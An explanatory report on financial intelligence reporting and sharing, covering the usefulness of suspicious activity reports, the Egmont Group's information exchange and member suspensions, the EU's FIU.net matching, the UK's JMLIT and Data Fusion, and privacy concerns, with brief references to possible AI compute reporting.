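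### Reports that become useful later

Defenders of mass reporting reply that nobody can know in advance which report will matter. A bank may report an odd payment in 2020 that means nothing to anyone at the time. In 2026, a detective searches the database for a suspect's name and finds the payment, along with an account she hadn't known about. A study that covered only 2020 would have counted the report as useless.

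This is a good argument, and it matches how American agencies work. They searched the database more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025, mostly through their own systems. A single case can also draw on hundreds of reports. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, or about 440 per case. These were showcase investigations, but they suggest that many reports each contribute a little, which a count of reports that "led to" a conviction would miss.

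The share of cash reports that agencies access rises only slightly with time. GAO found that agencies had accessed 5.7% of them through the portal within three years of filing and 6.6% within five. For reports from 2014, the only ones old enough to check, the share after nine years was 7.6%. SARs may stay useful for longer, since a suspicion about a person could become relevant whenever that person turns up in another case.

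The reply also weakens the crying wolf argument for some kinds of reports. Unnecessary reports burden an analyst who has to read everything that comes in and choose what to pursue, but they mostly don't affect a detective searching for a particular name, because the search leaves out reports on other people. Extra records can still produce false matches, and some officials told GAO that this happens with cash reports that list many people. But threshold reports work mainly as an archive, so a low rate of use is weaker evidence against them than against reports meant as warnings. The same would probably be true of most compute reports.

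### Feedback to the firms that report

Banks usually don't know which of their reports are useful. If they did, they could file fewer useless ones. In its 2022 study, GAO found that FinCEN couldn't give banks comprehensive feedback because police and other agencies mostly didn't record how they used reports or whether the reports affected their cases.

Congress had tried to fix this with a law passed for fiscal year 2021, which required the Department of Justice to publish yearly statistics on the use of reports, including how often they contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted supplied those statistics, and its first annual report relied on descriptions and on numbers that FinCEN already had.

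Secrecy is part of the difficulty. An investigator may give the prosecutor only the bank's records, without mentioning the SAR that led to them. At the FBI, a central team screens reports and sends on the results, so an agent may not know that a SAR contributed to her case. "Use" is also hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether the police should count a SAR that confirms an address they already had.

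Other countries have similar problems. The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) reviewed official evaluations of 23 countries and territories, mostly in Europe. Poor or defensive reports, particularly from outside the financial sector, were a recurring weakness in places with moderate or low ratings, and some of these places also gave firms too little feedback. The review sorted evaluators' comments into themes, so it doesn't measure how many reports were bad. Some countries try to improve reporting through partnerships in which banks and police discuss cases directly.

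An AI reporting unit would have an advantage here because it could require everyone who opened a compute report to record why they opened it and what came of it. This requirement is much easier to set up with a few hundred reports than to add to a database of millions.

### Cutting low-value reports

Raising the reporting thresholds, as the US Treasury is considering, is the most direct way to reduce the volume. According to FinCEN figures in GAO's 2020 study, doubling the thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports by 65% and their suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Adjusting the $10,000 cash threshold fully for inflation would have cut cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

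Police agencies generally worry that raising the $10,000 threshold for cash reports would lose them information. In nearly half of the investigations that the criminal branch of the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025, there was a cash report for less than $20,000 on the main suspect. Doubling the threshold would remove those reports, although many of those suspects probably also had SARs or larger cash reports on them. In GAO's 2024 survey, an estimated 90% of agencies could have used SARs in place of cash reports, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

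That substitution might work less well if the threshold were raised. Some SARs exist only because criminals split their deposits to stay below $10,000, and firms report more than 900,000 instances of this a year. If the threshold were $20,000, someone with $18,000 in drug money could deposit it all at once. The bank would file no cash report and might see nothing suspicious either.

A more selective cut in reporting might lose fewer of the reports that agencies use. In fiscal year 2023, agencies accessed 9.8% of the previous five years' cash reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, but only 2.7% of those from banks and similar institutions. They also accessed a below-average share of reports involving petrol stations, restaurants and grocery shops, which routinely handle a lot of cash. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

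## How does the Egmont Group exchange information and discipline its members?

A report that no investigator opens at home may still help one abroad, but only if someone there learns that it exists. In June 1995, 13 national units met at the Egmont Palace in Brussels and formed an informal network to share such information. They launched a secure messaging system, the Egmont Secure Web, in 1997. The network had no formal constitution until 2007, when its members adopted a charter and set up a permanent secretariat in Canada.

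Membership grew from 151 to 182 in the ten years to July 2025, according to the Egmont Group's annual report. (The Egmont Group's *2025 Egmont Plenary, Luxembourg Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2025) gives 181, because it leaves out Nauru.) The total has since reached 186. Members include the units of governments on poor terms with each other, such as those of the United States, Cuba and Venezuela; Israel, Palestine and Syria; and Russia and Ukraine.

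### An association of agencies

The Egmont Group's members are agencies rather than states, and the group is not based on a treaty. The heads of the units adopted its charter and can change it by consensus. The charter is "binding", but no court enforces it, and the worst penalty is expulsion.

This makes the rules fairly quick to change. The heads could adopt the 18 independence requirements on their own authority, whereas a treaty amendment might have spent years in national parliaments. But an agency can promise only what its country's law already allows. If a secrecy law stops a unit from answering foreign requests, signing a charter doesn't change that law. The group can only keep the unit out until the law changes, so the Egmont Group's charter requires every member to be willing and legally able to exchange information with all the others.

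Some units also need a bilateral memorandum with a counterpart before they can share anything with it. Members signed 47 of these memoranda at the 2025 plenary and, according to the Egmont Group, 33 more at the 2026 plenary. A group of 186 members has 17,205 possible pairs, so the system would hardly work if every pair needed a memorandum.

Each unit keeps its own suspicious transaction reports. The secretariat runs the secure web from day to day but doesn't collect or analyse the reports, and the charter doesn't provide for a central database. A unit that wants information has to ask the unit that holds it.

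### One request from start to finish

Suppose the analyst in Rwanda suspects a company in Kigali of sending bribes to an account in Warsaw. The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which bind every member, govern her request. She should describe the case, explain how it connects to Poland, give the reason for the request and, as far as she can, say how she will use the answer. She might write that the Warsaw account received three transfers from the company and that she expects to pass the results to anti-corruption prosecutors.

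The request has to be specific and no wider than the case needs. A request for every Polish account with a Rwandan owner would be too broad. If the requester wants ten years of records, she should explain why she needs ten. She should mark an urgent request as urgent and explain why. She also has to explain the link to each country she asks, so she shouldn't send the same request to 40 units in the hope that one of them knows something.

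This last rule saves the other units a lot of pointless work, but it also means she must already have some idea of where the money went. If the company has a second account in Portugal that she has never heard of, the procedure won't lead her to it.

The Polish unit should acknowledge the request and then search on her behalf. It should be able to make the same enquiries it could make in a Polish case and share the results. These enquiries can cover its own files of suspicious transaction reports, further records from the bank, and police or company records. What she gets therefore depends heavily on the Polish unit's powers. If the money is still in the account, she may want the Polish unit to suspend a transfer. The Principles advise her to check first whether it can. About 30% of the units in the 2025 survey had no such power.

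Units are "encouraged" to send at least an interim, partial or negative response within 30 business days, or about six weeks. A unit can meet this target by replying that it is still searching, and even a full answer after six weeks would be far too late to stop a payment. For an urgent request, the unit that receives it should make its best efforts to reply by the date the requesting unit gives.

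### Limits on use and grounds for refusal

The Polish unit's answer should state how the analyst who asked may use the information. She can use it freely in her own unit's analysis. She needs the Polish unit's agreement before she passes it to anyone else or uses it in an investigation or court case, a rule known as prior consent.

In 2022 the group relaxed this rule. If she named the prosecutors in her request and the Polish unit's answer doesn't explicitly refuse, she may now assume that she can share the information with them. She would still have to ask the Polish unit again if the Rwandan tax office later wanted a copy. In countries where the police can search the unit's database directly, the unit must keep foreign information separate enough that the police see only what the sender has allowed.

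The Polish unit should refuse consent only if the proposed use falls outside its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, could impair a criminal investigation, would clearly be disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person or of Poland, or would conflict with fundamental principles of Polish law. It must explain any refusal. The last two grounds leave room for judgement, and a unit that wanted to protect a well-connected customer could probably use one of them to justify refusing.

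Separate rules cover when a unit may refuse to help. A unit shouldn't turn down a request because it also involves tax, because banks owe their customers secrecy, or because the requesting unit is part of a police force and the answering unit is not. It may refuse because of an ongoing domestic investigation only if helping would impede that investigation. It may also refuse if the requester can't keep the information safe, doesn't answer requests itself, or has repeatedly cooperated badly.

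Because the exchange of information is reciprocal, members can punish one another without going through the group. If a unit ignores requests from other units, they will start to ignore its requests too. But this works best between units that need each other about equally. A small unit with four analysts may fail to answer because it is overwhelmed, and it would then lose help that it badly needs.

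Prosecutors who want bank records they can use in court normally have to obtain them separately, as in a domestic case. When the records are abroad, they do this through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure between governments. In one case from the group's annual report, India's FIU investigated an illegal foreign-exchange trading platform that had moved customers' money through about 1,000 bank accounts and shell companies. Seven foreign units answered its requests over the secure web and helped it trace the people behind the scheme and the property they had bought abroad. The authorities then used legal assistance treaties to attach assets worth about $194 million, roughly a quarter of them outside India. The case was a finalist for the group's yearly award, so most requests presumably achieve much less.

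### Information sent without a request

A unit can also send information without being asked, which is called a spontaneous disclosure. If a Polish bank reports a customer who gives an address in Kigali, the Polish unit can forward what it knows to the Rwandan unit. The Rwandan unit doesn't have to reply, but if the tip leads to a successful investigation or prosecution, it should try to tell the Polish unit how useful the information was. The limits on use are the same as for information sent in response to a request.

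Spontaneous disclosures partly solve the problem of the unknown second account, because the Rwandan analyst no longer has to guess where to look. But someone in the other country has to notice the connection to Rwanda, which is easy when the customer has a Rwandan passport and much harder when the account belongs to a Cypriot company and the Rwandan owner's name appears nowhere in the bank's report.

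### How much the units exchange

In 2024, members reported sending 22,625 requests to one another and 106,736 spontaneous disclosures. The second figure includes disclosures to other foreign authorities, such as police forces, so it overstates the traffic between FIUs by an unknown amount.

The same units received 22.6 million suspicion-based reports, or about 1,000 for every request they sent. If 139 units supplied both figures, the average unit sent 163 requests in the year, or about three a week.

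The ratio needn't mean that the network is failing. Most suspicious payments probably involve only one country, and a very large share of all reports comes from the United States. A single request can also cover more than 50 people or companies. Countries also seem to vary widely around the average. Jersey, for example, sent 780 intelligence reports to other countries in 2025.

The figures don't show how many connections FIUs missed. If the Polish and Portuguese FIUs each hold a report about the same man and neither knows about the other's, neither sends a request, and no statistic records the missed match. Participants at a summit of officials, banks and campaigners in Vilnius in October 2026 thought this was a problem. The GCFFC, the coalition that organised the summit, wrote in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) that FIUs "receive reports they cannot match across borders".

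### Matching in the European Union

The EU has gone furthest in dealing with this. Its units have their own network, FIU.net, which the Egmont Principles accept as an equivalent to the Egmont Secure Web. EU law also requires a unit that receives a report concerning another member state to forward it promptly, whereas the Egmont Principles only encourage spontaneous disclosures. Some of the 106,736 disclosures are probably routine forwarding between EU units.

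FIU.net also lets units compare their lists of names without showing them to each other. EU legislation has called for this kind of matching since 2015. In simplified terms, every unit puts its names and dates of birth through the same mathematical function, which turns each person into a short code. The same person always produces the same code, but nobody can run the function backwards to recover the name. The Dutch unit gives its list of codes to the Polish unit. A Polish analyst who is interested in a particular woman works out her code and checks whether it is on the Dutch list. The analyst sends the Dutch unit an ordinary request only if there is a match, so otherwise the Dutch unit doesn't learn about the search.

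Shorter codes produce more false matches, but they also better protect the people on the list. Suppose there are a million possible codes and the Dutch list has 10,000 people on it. An unrelated name then has about a 1% chance of matching somebody's code by accident, so an analyst who checks 5,000 unrelated names will get about 50 false matches. But the EU has some 450 million inhabitants, so about 450 of them share each code, and a thief who stole the list couldn't be sure which of them was on the Dutch list.

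With a trillion possible codes, false matches would almost disappear, but a dishonest analyst could compute the codes for a thousand journalists or business rivals and learn, with near certainty, which of them were on the Dutch list. Units therefore have to trade accuracy against secrecy. These figures are illustrative and don't describe FIU.net's actual settings. Spelling also causes problems, because "Nowak" and "Novak" give unrelated codes unless every unit standardizes names in the same way first.

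EU members took several years to settle who could host FIU.net, even though they share a parliament, a court and a data protection law. Europol took over the network in 2016. In 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor objected, because the units hold data on many people who are not suspects in the sense that Europol's rules require. The European Commission took the network over in 2021, and EU law now provides for it to pass to the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt.

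AMLA will also organise joint analyses, in which analysts from several units work on the same case and compare their information. In an ordinary exchange, one unit answers another's question, and neither sees the other's whole file. AMLA can help choose the cases and coordinate the work, though a national unit can decline to take part if it explains why. Joint analysis should suit cases such as a fraud with victims in five countries and accounts in four others, where no single unit would know which questions to ask. AMLA only started work in 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well it organises these analyses.

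The Egmont Group is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. It is developing a matching system for the secure web, and the heads of its member units endorsed improvements for analysis across jurisdictions in July 2025. The group has published very little about how the matching would work, and it didn't mention a launch in its statement after the July 2026 plenary. The units of Poland, Estonia, Ukraine and Lithuania have contributed to a project on joint analysis. The Egmont Group says a working group approved a new project in 2026 on how to put joint analyses into practice.

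A worldwide version would take longer because misuse would be harder to punish. An EU unit that misuses a match breaks EU law, and someone can take it to court. Under Egmont rules, the other members could only complain about a unit that did this and perhaps cut it off.

### Consensus and money

The heads of the member units govern the group. They meet at least once a year, admit and suspend members, approve the budget and choose the chair, an official from one of the units who serves for two years at a time. Elżbieta Franków-Jaśkiewicz of the Polish unit has been chair since 2023, and the heads re-elected her in July 2026.

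The heads decide by consensus, which under the charter doesn't require unanimity. A member that objects to a decision must give substantial reasons, and the chair judges whether it has. The other members must then address the objection, and once the chair thinks they have, the objector can't block the decision on its own. Without such a rule, a unit could veto its own suspension. But the rule gives the chair a good deal of power. It also refers only to a single member, so several determined objectors could presumably still hold up a decision, or at least make the chair reluctant to declare a consensus.

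Every member pays an annual contribution made up of a base amount and an additional amount. The additional amount rises progressively with the size of the country's economy (weighted 75%) and its income per person (25%), between a minimum and a maximum. Poor countries can therefore join for little money, and the largest don't bear the whole cost.

These contributions finance the secretariat, but much of the group's other work depends on gifts. The US State Department, Australia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, among others, have given money for training. FinCEN helped design and introduce the new version of the secure web, which started in 2023, and units from Canada to Qatar have lent staff to the secretariat. The secretariat and a committee screen voluntary contributions for conflicts of interest before the heads decide whether to accept them. Even so, the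 members that supply staff and software probably have more influence than a formal rule of equality among units would suggest.

### What happens to a member that breaks the rules

The group deals with most breaches through its Support and Compliance Process, which it introduced in 2014 and has recently been rewriting. A formal complaint by one member about another can start a review. A working group of officials from other units examines the case and, if it finds a breach, agrees a plan with the unit to correct it. The process is "support first" because the group assumes that a failing unit more often lacks money or legal powers than good will. If support doesn't work, the heads of the member units can suspend or expel the member.

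In 2024–25 the working group finished reviews of two formal complaints and found the units concerned non-compliant with some of the requirements. The group didn't publish their names. This may make it easier for a unit to admit a problem, but outsiders can't tell which units are unreliable or whether the plans worked. The FATF, by contrast, publishes names and relies on public embarrassment.

The process is faster in emergencies. If a member poses a proven security threat, the chair can disconnect it from the secure web after consulting a committee, but must then immediately ask the heads to confirm the decision.

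Nigeria is the clearest example of a suspension that worked. According to Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*, the group suspended Nigeria's unit in July 2017 and threatened to expel it because the unit had repeatedly failed to keep other units' intelligence confidential and wasn't independent of the government. At the time, the unit was part of Nigeria's anti-corruption police. In 2018 Nigeria passed a law that made it a separate agency, and the group lifted the suspension that September. By 2025 a Nigerian official was one of the group's vice-chairs.

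The threat worked partly because Nigeria knew what it had to change, could change it with a new law, and badly wanted foreign help in tracing stolen public money. But for about 14 months, the suspension also hampered the investigators looking for that money. The group suspended El Salvador's unit in October 2018 for a lack of autonomy, and that unit has also since returned.

### Political misuse

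The prior consent rule depends on people who may have strong reasons to break it. In 2024 the group cut off Colombia's unit from the secure web over what AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia* describes as the unauthorised disclosure of another member's information. President Gustavo Petro had revealed details in a televised speech about cash payments for the Israeli spyware Pegasus, which he said Colombian police had bought under his predecessor. The foreign unit had supplied its information in confidence, though many Colombians would think they had a right to know it. The head of an FIU cannot reliably promise confidentiality if the president can override that promise.

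A government could also misuse the channel to obtain information. It could invent a money laundering case against an exiled opponent and have its unit request his bank records from the country where he lives. The unit that receives the request sees only what the requester chooses to tell it about the case. It can ask for more detail, or refuse if the request seems disproportionate, but it can't inspect the requester's files.

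Znotina, in *Right decision to suspend Russia from Egmont*, accused Russia of doing this and described its unit's requests as political and aimed at opponents. Her claim deserves some attention because she used to run Latvia's FIU and would have had reason to see Russian requests. But the article is an opinion column, and no public record seems to document a particular request of this kind. The lack of a record isn't very reassuring, because both units have to keep requests secret and the target would normally never find out.

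### Russia's suspension

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which left two members of the group at war with each other. The heads first acted on 13 December that year, when they barred Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring, from hosting meetings, attending them in person, taking part in projects and holding leadership positions (Egmont Group, 2022). They also ended an agreement under which the unit gave the secretariat support in kind, and postponed its payments to the group. The members reached consensus only after long debate, according to the State Financial Monitoring Service of Ukraine's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units applies countermeasures against rosfinmonitoring*.

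None of these measures removed Russia from the secure web. Russia lost access when the group suspended its membership on 18 October 2023, nearly 20 months after the invasion. The Egmont Group (2023) explained that Rosfinmonitoring's position on its government's actions, and how it had chosen to communicate, had severely eroded trust. The suspension would last as long as the group's interests required. The U.S. Treasury (2023) welcomed the decision as "historic".

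Rosfinmonitoring replied that the decision was political, had no legal grounds, and violated the group's charter. The unit's head, Yury Chikhanchin, told President Putin that it could no longer receive information online and was looking for other channels, according to TASS's *Suspending Russia’s Egmont membership only helps criminal underbelly*. TASS reported that the unit also warned that some international investigations would have to stop.

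The legal complaint has some merit. The current charter lets the heads suspend members that fail to meet the charter or the Principles. In its public explanation, the group objected to Rosfinmonitoring's position on a war. Unlike in Nigeria's case, it didn't accuse the unit of leaking information or ignoring requests.

In the group's defence, both the charter and the Principles make mutual trust the basis of all cooperation, and the charter reserves to the heads every power they haven't delegated. The practical argument seems stronger than this textual one. A unit with any independence might have kept quiet about the war, and one that openly sides with its government gives others a reason to doubt that it would protect Ukrainian information or that its requests are really about crime. It is not publicly known whether Russia formally objected at the meeting, or how the chair handled any objection.

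The group later reviewed how it should handle conflicts like this and decided to remain "apolitical" and keep relying on its existing documents and emergency powers rather than write new rules. The heads can therefore respond to each crisis as they see fit, but a member can't know in advance what its government would have to do to get it suspended. Rosfinmonitoring was still on the member list in the 2024–25 annual report, and the group doesn't appear to have lifted the suspension since.

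Nigeria could end its suspension by passing a law, but Rosfinmonitoring's seems unlikely to end without a change in Russian policy, which Rosfinmonitoring doesn't control. Suspending Rosfinmonitoring protects the other members' information but probably won't change anyone's behaviour.

### China's absence

Mainland China's unit, part of the central bank, has never belonged to the Egmont Group. Hong Kong and Macao are members in their own right, and so is Taiwan. Iran, Pakistan and Vietnam are not members either, but China is by far the largest economy outside the group. China has been a member of the FATF since 2007, and under the FATF's standards every FIU should apply to join Egmont.

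The group gives no reason for China's absence, but Taiwan's membership is a plausible one. A member must be willing to exchange information with all the other units, and Beijing generally opposes treating Taiwanese agencies as the equals of national ones. Taiwan's unit is also unusually active. It has lent the secretariat a member of staff since 2015, helps review membership applications, and won the group's award for the best case in 2026. Taiwan's membership can't be the whole explanation, however, since China and Taiwan both belong to the FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific. The independence requirements could be another obstacle, as could a reluctance to let foreign units ask about Chinese accounts.

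Other countries can still make bilateral agreements with the Chinese unit, as FinCEN did with a memorandum in 2015. But these agreements lack the group's compliance process, so if China ignores a request, the other side has nobody to complain to. This gap would matter more for compute reports, because China is one of the two countries whose AI projects the others would most want to know about.

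## What do partnerships such as the UK taskforce add?

Every exchange between FIUs depends on reports from firms that mostly didn't know what investigators were looking for. A bank can see its customer's payments, but not the police file on him or his accounts at other banks. The police have the file but may not know where he banks. The Egmont Group's *Effective PPPs Practical Guidance Report* (2026) recommends partnerships largely because they combine the authorities' investigative powers and secret intelligence with the firms' transaction records.

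Neither FIUs nor private firms were happy with reporting alone. U4's *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing*, a review from an anti-corruption research centre, cites 2017 interviews in which heads of FIUs estimated that 80% to 90% of suspicion-based reports had no immediate value to active investigations. Among senior financial crime staff at private firms, 85% to 95% disagreed that the reporting system led to the effective discovery and disruption of crime.

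A public-private partnership is a standing arrangement in which authorities and firms share and analyse information beyond the reports that firms file. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) counts at least 84 of them worldwide. Many share only trends and warning signs. In 2021, for example, Latvia's FIU and the country's four largest banks listed signs of corruption, and reports about corruption then rose from 67 in 2021 to 104 in 2022. Fewer partnerships exchange the names and account numbers that detectives need to investigate a particular suspect.

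### How JMLIT works

The best-known partnership that exchanges names is the UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT). It began as a pilot in 2015, when no comparable country had anything like it, according to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025). It has since grown from 12 members to more than 200, and now includes telecoms companies, technology firms and cryptocurrency businesses as well as banks.

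Live cases go to the taskforce's operations group. *Multi Agency Collaboration*, a set of slides from soon after the pilot ended in April 2016, describes a weekly meeting at the National Crime Agency's London headquarters. Thirteen banks attended, along with police, tax officials and two anti-fraud bodies. Everyone in the group had passed security vetting, so an investigator could name a suspect and explain the case. By 2018 the group was considering roughly three cases a week, according to *MER United Kingdom 2018*, FATF's evaluation of the UK's defences against money laundering. Banks can also propose cases, but a team at the agency has to authorise them.

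The legal basis is section 7 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*, known as an information gateway. Anyone outside the intelligence services may give the National Crime Agency information that helps it carry out its functions, and the agency may pass information on for purposes such as preventing or detecting crime. A bank that uses the gateway doesn't breach its duty of confidence to the customer, even if it hands over personal banking records. But the section only permits disclosure, so a bank can decline to share information. It also covers only information going to or from the agency, so anything shared under it has to pass through the agency.

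U4 describes a 2022 case in which the Ministry of Defence Police were investigating a company suspected of fraud and money laundering over a public defence contract. The police could have obtained a court order for the company's records at a particular bank, but they didn't know about all of its accounts. The operations group identified 45 accounts that were new to them, and the authorities eventually froze £53 million.

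If such a search makes a bank suspicious, the bank must also file an ordinary SAR. FATF evaluators thought these reports were of a very high standard, which makes sense because the bank already knows what the investigator wants.

Even a small find can be useful. In 2023, JMLIT helped the National Crime Agency's cyber crime unit find 11 new subjects and one new bank account linked to Reveton, an early business that rented out ransomware to less skilled criminals. According to the agency, this helped investigators work out the real identities of several suspects, including a Belarusian, Maksim Silnikau. Police arrested him in Spain that year, and he was later extradited to the United States.

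Alongside the operations group, JMLIT set up expert groups on subjects such as corruption, human trafficking and laundering through trade, which studied criminal methods rather than individual suspects. Permanent "threat groups" and temporary "cells" now do similar work. One cell of 13 public and private organisations studied sexual exploitation and gave awareness sessions to more than 1,000 people in the private sector, according to the National Economic Crime Centre, the part of the National Crime Agency that runs JMLIT.

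Much of this work ends up in alerts to the wider financial sector. The National Crime Agency issued 13 in 2025–26, including one about criminals who add stolen bank cards to payment apps on their own phones. A small bank that has never attended a JMLIT meeting can use an alert like this to check its own customers. The FATF's evaluators found that banks outside the taskforce had filed SARs because of the alerts.

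### Ten years of results

By July 2025, JMLIT and the partnerships that grew out of it had supported more than 1,200 operations. The National Crime Agency credits them with intelligence that led to over 419 arrests and the seizure or restraint of more than £250 million. In 2025–26, JMLIT helped identify 326 new suspects. The table gives figures from the FATF's evaluation, the agency's *National Economic Crime Centre* page and the centre's last two annual reports.

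| | 2015 to the 2018 evaluation | 2015 to end of 2024 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New accounts identified | 3,369 | over 10,700 | over 900 | 1,638 |
| Accounts closed | over 1,563 | over 8,100 | not given | not given |
| Arrests | 105 | over 391 | not given | 105 |
| Money frozen, seized or otherwise identified | about £9 million | over £248 million | over £66 million | £47.2 million |

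The money varies a lot from year to year. Between 2024–25 and 2025–26, the number of new accounts rose by about 80% while the money fell by more than a quarter. A few large cases probably explain much of the variation. The £53 million in the defence case equals about a fifth of the total to the end of 2024.

These are the agency's own counts, and they include results that JMLIT generated "directly or indirectly". An arrest can therefore count even if a bank's answer was only one of many things that led to it. The £47.2 million also combines money the authorities seized with money they identified, so it doesn't show how much criminals permanently lost.

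A bigger problem is that the figures have no comparison group. The police might have found many of the same accounts through court orders, though more slowly. JMLIT also takes on high-priority cases involving several banks, where one would expect to find many accounts and a lot of money. To measure what it adds, a researcher would have to compare its cases with similar ones the police handled without it. Nobody seems to have done this. U4 looked for comprehensive independent studies of how effective such partnerships are in any country and found none.

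JMLIT is also small next to ordinary reporting. Its £250 million over ten years is less than the £382.6 million that British authorities denied to suspected criminals in 2024–25 alone after firms asked for a defence against money laundering. But its average per case is much higher, at about £208,000 for each JMLIT operation compared with roughly £6,600 for each of those requests. Some of the difference must come from the choice of cases, but it is consistent with the idea that a bank finds more when it knows what to look for.

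### Data Fusion and the Online Crime Centre

Investigators who come to JMLIT usually have a suspect already, whereas Data Fusion is meant to find suspects nobody has asked about. In a Joint Analytical Team inside the National Crime Agency, bank staff and law enforcement officers combine banks' transaction data on higher-risk customers with SARs, fraud reports and other crime data. Suppose customers of three banks each pay in a few thousand pounds of cash a week and send it to the same company. Each bank might see nothing worth reporting, but an analyst with all three sets of data could see the pattern.

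A pilot with seven banks produced 338 reports on particular suspects or accounts and eight on broader threats in 2024–25, according to the National Economic Crime Centre. It led to six new investigations, and two banks changed the rules that their software uses to flag transactions. Some of the reports also supported existing cases. In one of these, about a Western Balkans crime group, the intelligence helped officers arrest four people on suspicion of money laundering. As of July 2025, two were on bail and police had released the other two under investigation.

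Data Fusion became permanent that month and now involves eight banks, five of which have lent staff. By the time of its 2025–26 report, the National Crime Agency had sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence from the project to its own officers and other law enforcement teams, and more than 50 to banks. It says these led to over 50 "pieces of intelligence activity", a phrase that could cover anything from a database check to a major inquiry. The agency wants to add more data, use machine learning and large language models to analyse it, and turn the project into a full financial intelligence service by 2027–28.

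Banks see only part of a fraud, since many frauds start with a text message or a fake profile. In March 2026 the British government therefore announced an Online Crime Centre, which will bring telecoms, technology and cyber security firms together with banks, police and the intelligence community. It will focus first on fraud and high-volume cyber crime. The agency has been running pilots and expects the centre to be fully operational in 2027–28.

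An earlier case shows why the extra industries might help. Officials learned of a box of British SIM cards seized at the Thai border, apparently on its way to scam compounds in South East Asia. Scammers use such cards to receive the codes that verify new social media accounts. Phone companies could disconnect the numbers, but accounts the scammers had already set up would have kept working. The phone companies shared the numbers through Stop Scams UK, an industry group, so that technology firms could look for the accounts.

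The Online Crime Centre is supposed to make this kind of sharing routine and greatly expand it, including directly between private companies. It will need firm rules about what a company may do with another company's data, but the agency has said little about them so far.

### Designs in other countries

Australia has put bank staff and officials in the same office since 2017 through the Fintel Alliance. AUSTRAC, the national FIU, runs the alliance, which has more than 30 members. Sharing an office makes it quick to ask a question, since the person who can answer may be at the next desk. Analysts on loan from banks can see classified intelligence but may tell their employers only some of what they learn. An analyst on a bank's payroll may therefore know that one of its customers is a suspect but be unable to tell the bank.

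The alliance also has a shared system for analysing data, which it first used in 2024 to study money laundering across Australia's four largest banks. In 2025 it used the system on a large set of cash transactions and found previously unnoticed criminal networks. But according to iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub*, AUSTRAC considers the system limited in scale and automation, and plans to replace it with one that can run continuously rather than project by project.

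The United States has separate rules for government requests to firms and for sharing between firms. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, investigators who certify that they have credible evidence of terrorist financing or significant money laundering can ask FinCEN to send suspects' names to about 14,000 financial institutions. FinCEN normally sends a list every two weeks, and each institution has two weeks to search its current accounts, accounts from the past year and transactions from the past six months. The institution reports only whether it has a match. Investigators then need a subpoena or similar legal process to get the records.

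Section 314(a) reaches far more firms than JMLIT does, and they have to answer. But thousands of firms see the names of people the government suspects, and the government learns only where to look. A JMLIT investigator can explain a scheme to bankers, who may recognise it even when it is run under another name. Section 314(a) seems better for finding a known person's accounts, and JMLIT for working out who else is involved.

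Section 314(b) allows American institutions to share information with one another when they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. They must register with FinCEN and check that the other institution has too. The law then protects them from being sued for sharing. They may discuss the customer and the transactions, but must not reveal whether either institution has filed a SAR. Participation is voluntary, so a bank that asks for help may get no answer.

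Singapore's version has more detailed rules. The country's central bank launched COSMIC, a platform for sharing information about customers, with six large banks in April 2024. It covers three risks: shell companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows enough warning signs from a set list. More serious steps, such as volunteering information or putting a customer on a shared watchlist, require more signs than asking another bank a question. The law protects banks that share in good faith, a feature that the FATF also finds in JMLIT and other advanced partnerships.

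A more ambitious attempt began in 2020, when the Dutch banks ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to search their business customers' payments together, with codes in place of names. For example, a company might send €40,000 to a second company at another bank, the second might send it to a third, and the third might return it to the first. Each payment looks ordinary to the banks involved, and the circle can be detected only by somebody with all the data.

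The project raised privacy concerns. The Dutch data protection authority warned that a bill to extend joint monitoring would allow mass surveillance by banks. In 2024 the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027 and allows firms to share information mainly about higher-risk customers. The project also depended on combining the payments of ordinary customers, so the banks cut it back. In the example above, all three companies could have looked like ordinary customers until someone saw the circle.

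The Netherlands also has a partnership, the Fintell Alliance, between its FIU and four large banks. It has uncovered an underground banking network with more than 200 bank accounts, 600 companies and an estimated €200 million in suspicious transactions. Kosta and colleagues concluded in a 2024 legal analysis, cited by U4, that the alliance complied with data protection law because the FIU runs it and can rely on its existing legal powers. The banks' own project had no public agency running it under such powers.

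Few partnerships work across borders. Europol hosts one with around 100 member institutions and observers, but U4 found no public evidence of how often it exchanges information about particular suspects. A Singapore-led alliance against scams does seem to work on live cases. According to the FATF, it brought together 13 jurisdictions for an operation that led to more than 2,100 arrests and froze over 36,000 bank accounts. The authorities seized about S$28.2 million, less than S$800 per frozen account.

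### Privacy

When a bank files a SAR, it at least has a reason to suspect the customer. In a pooled dataset, most people have done nothing wrong, and they can't object because nobody tells them their data is included. Even a very accurate system will flag many innocent customers. Suppose 1,000 of a million customers are launderers, and the system correctly judges 99% of launderers and 99% of innocent customers. It will flag 990 launderers and 9,990 innocent people.

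The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, argued in 2023 that fighting crime is a public task and that limits on what banks share protect individuals. It wanted only public authorities to process information from suspicious transaction reports. Brewczyńska and Kosta went further in 2024, concluding that voluntary exchanges of personal data in partnerships generally violate EU law's requirements of necessity and proportionality.

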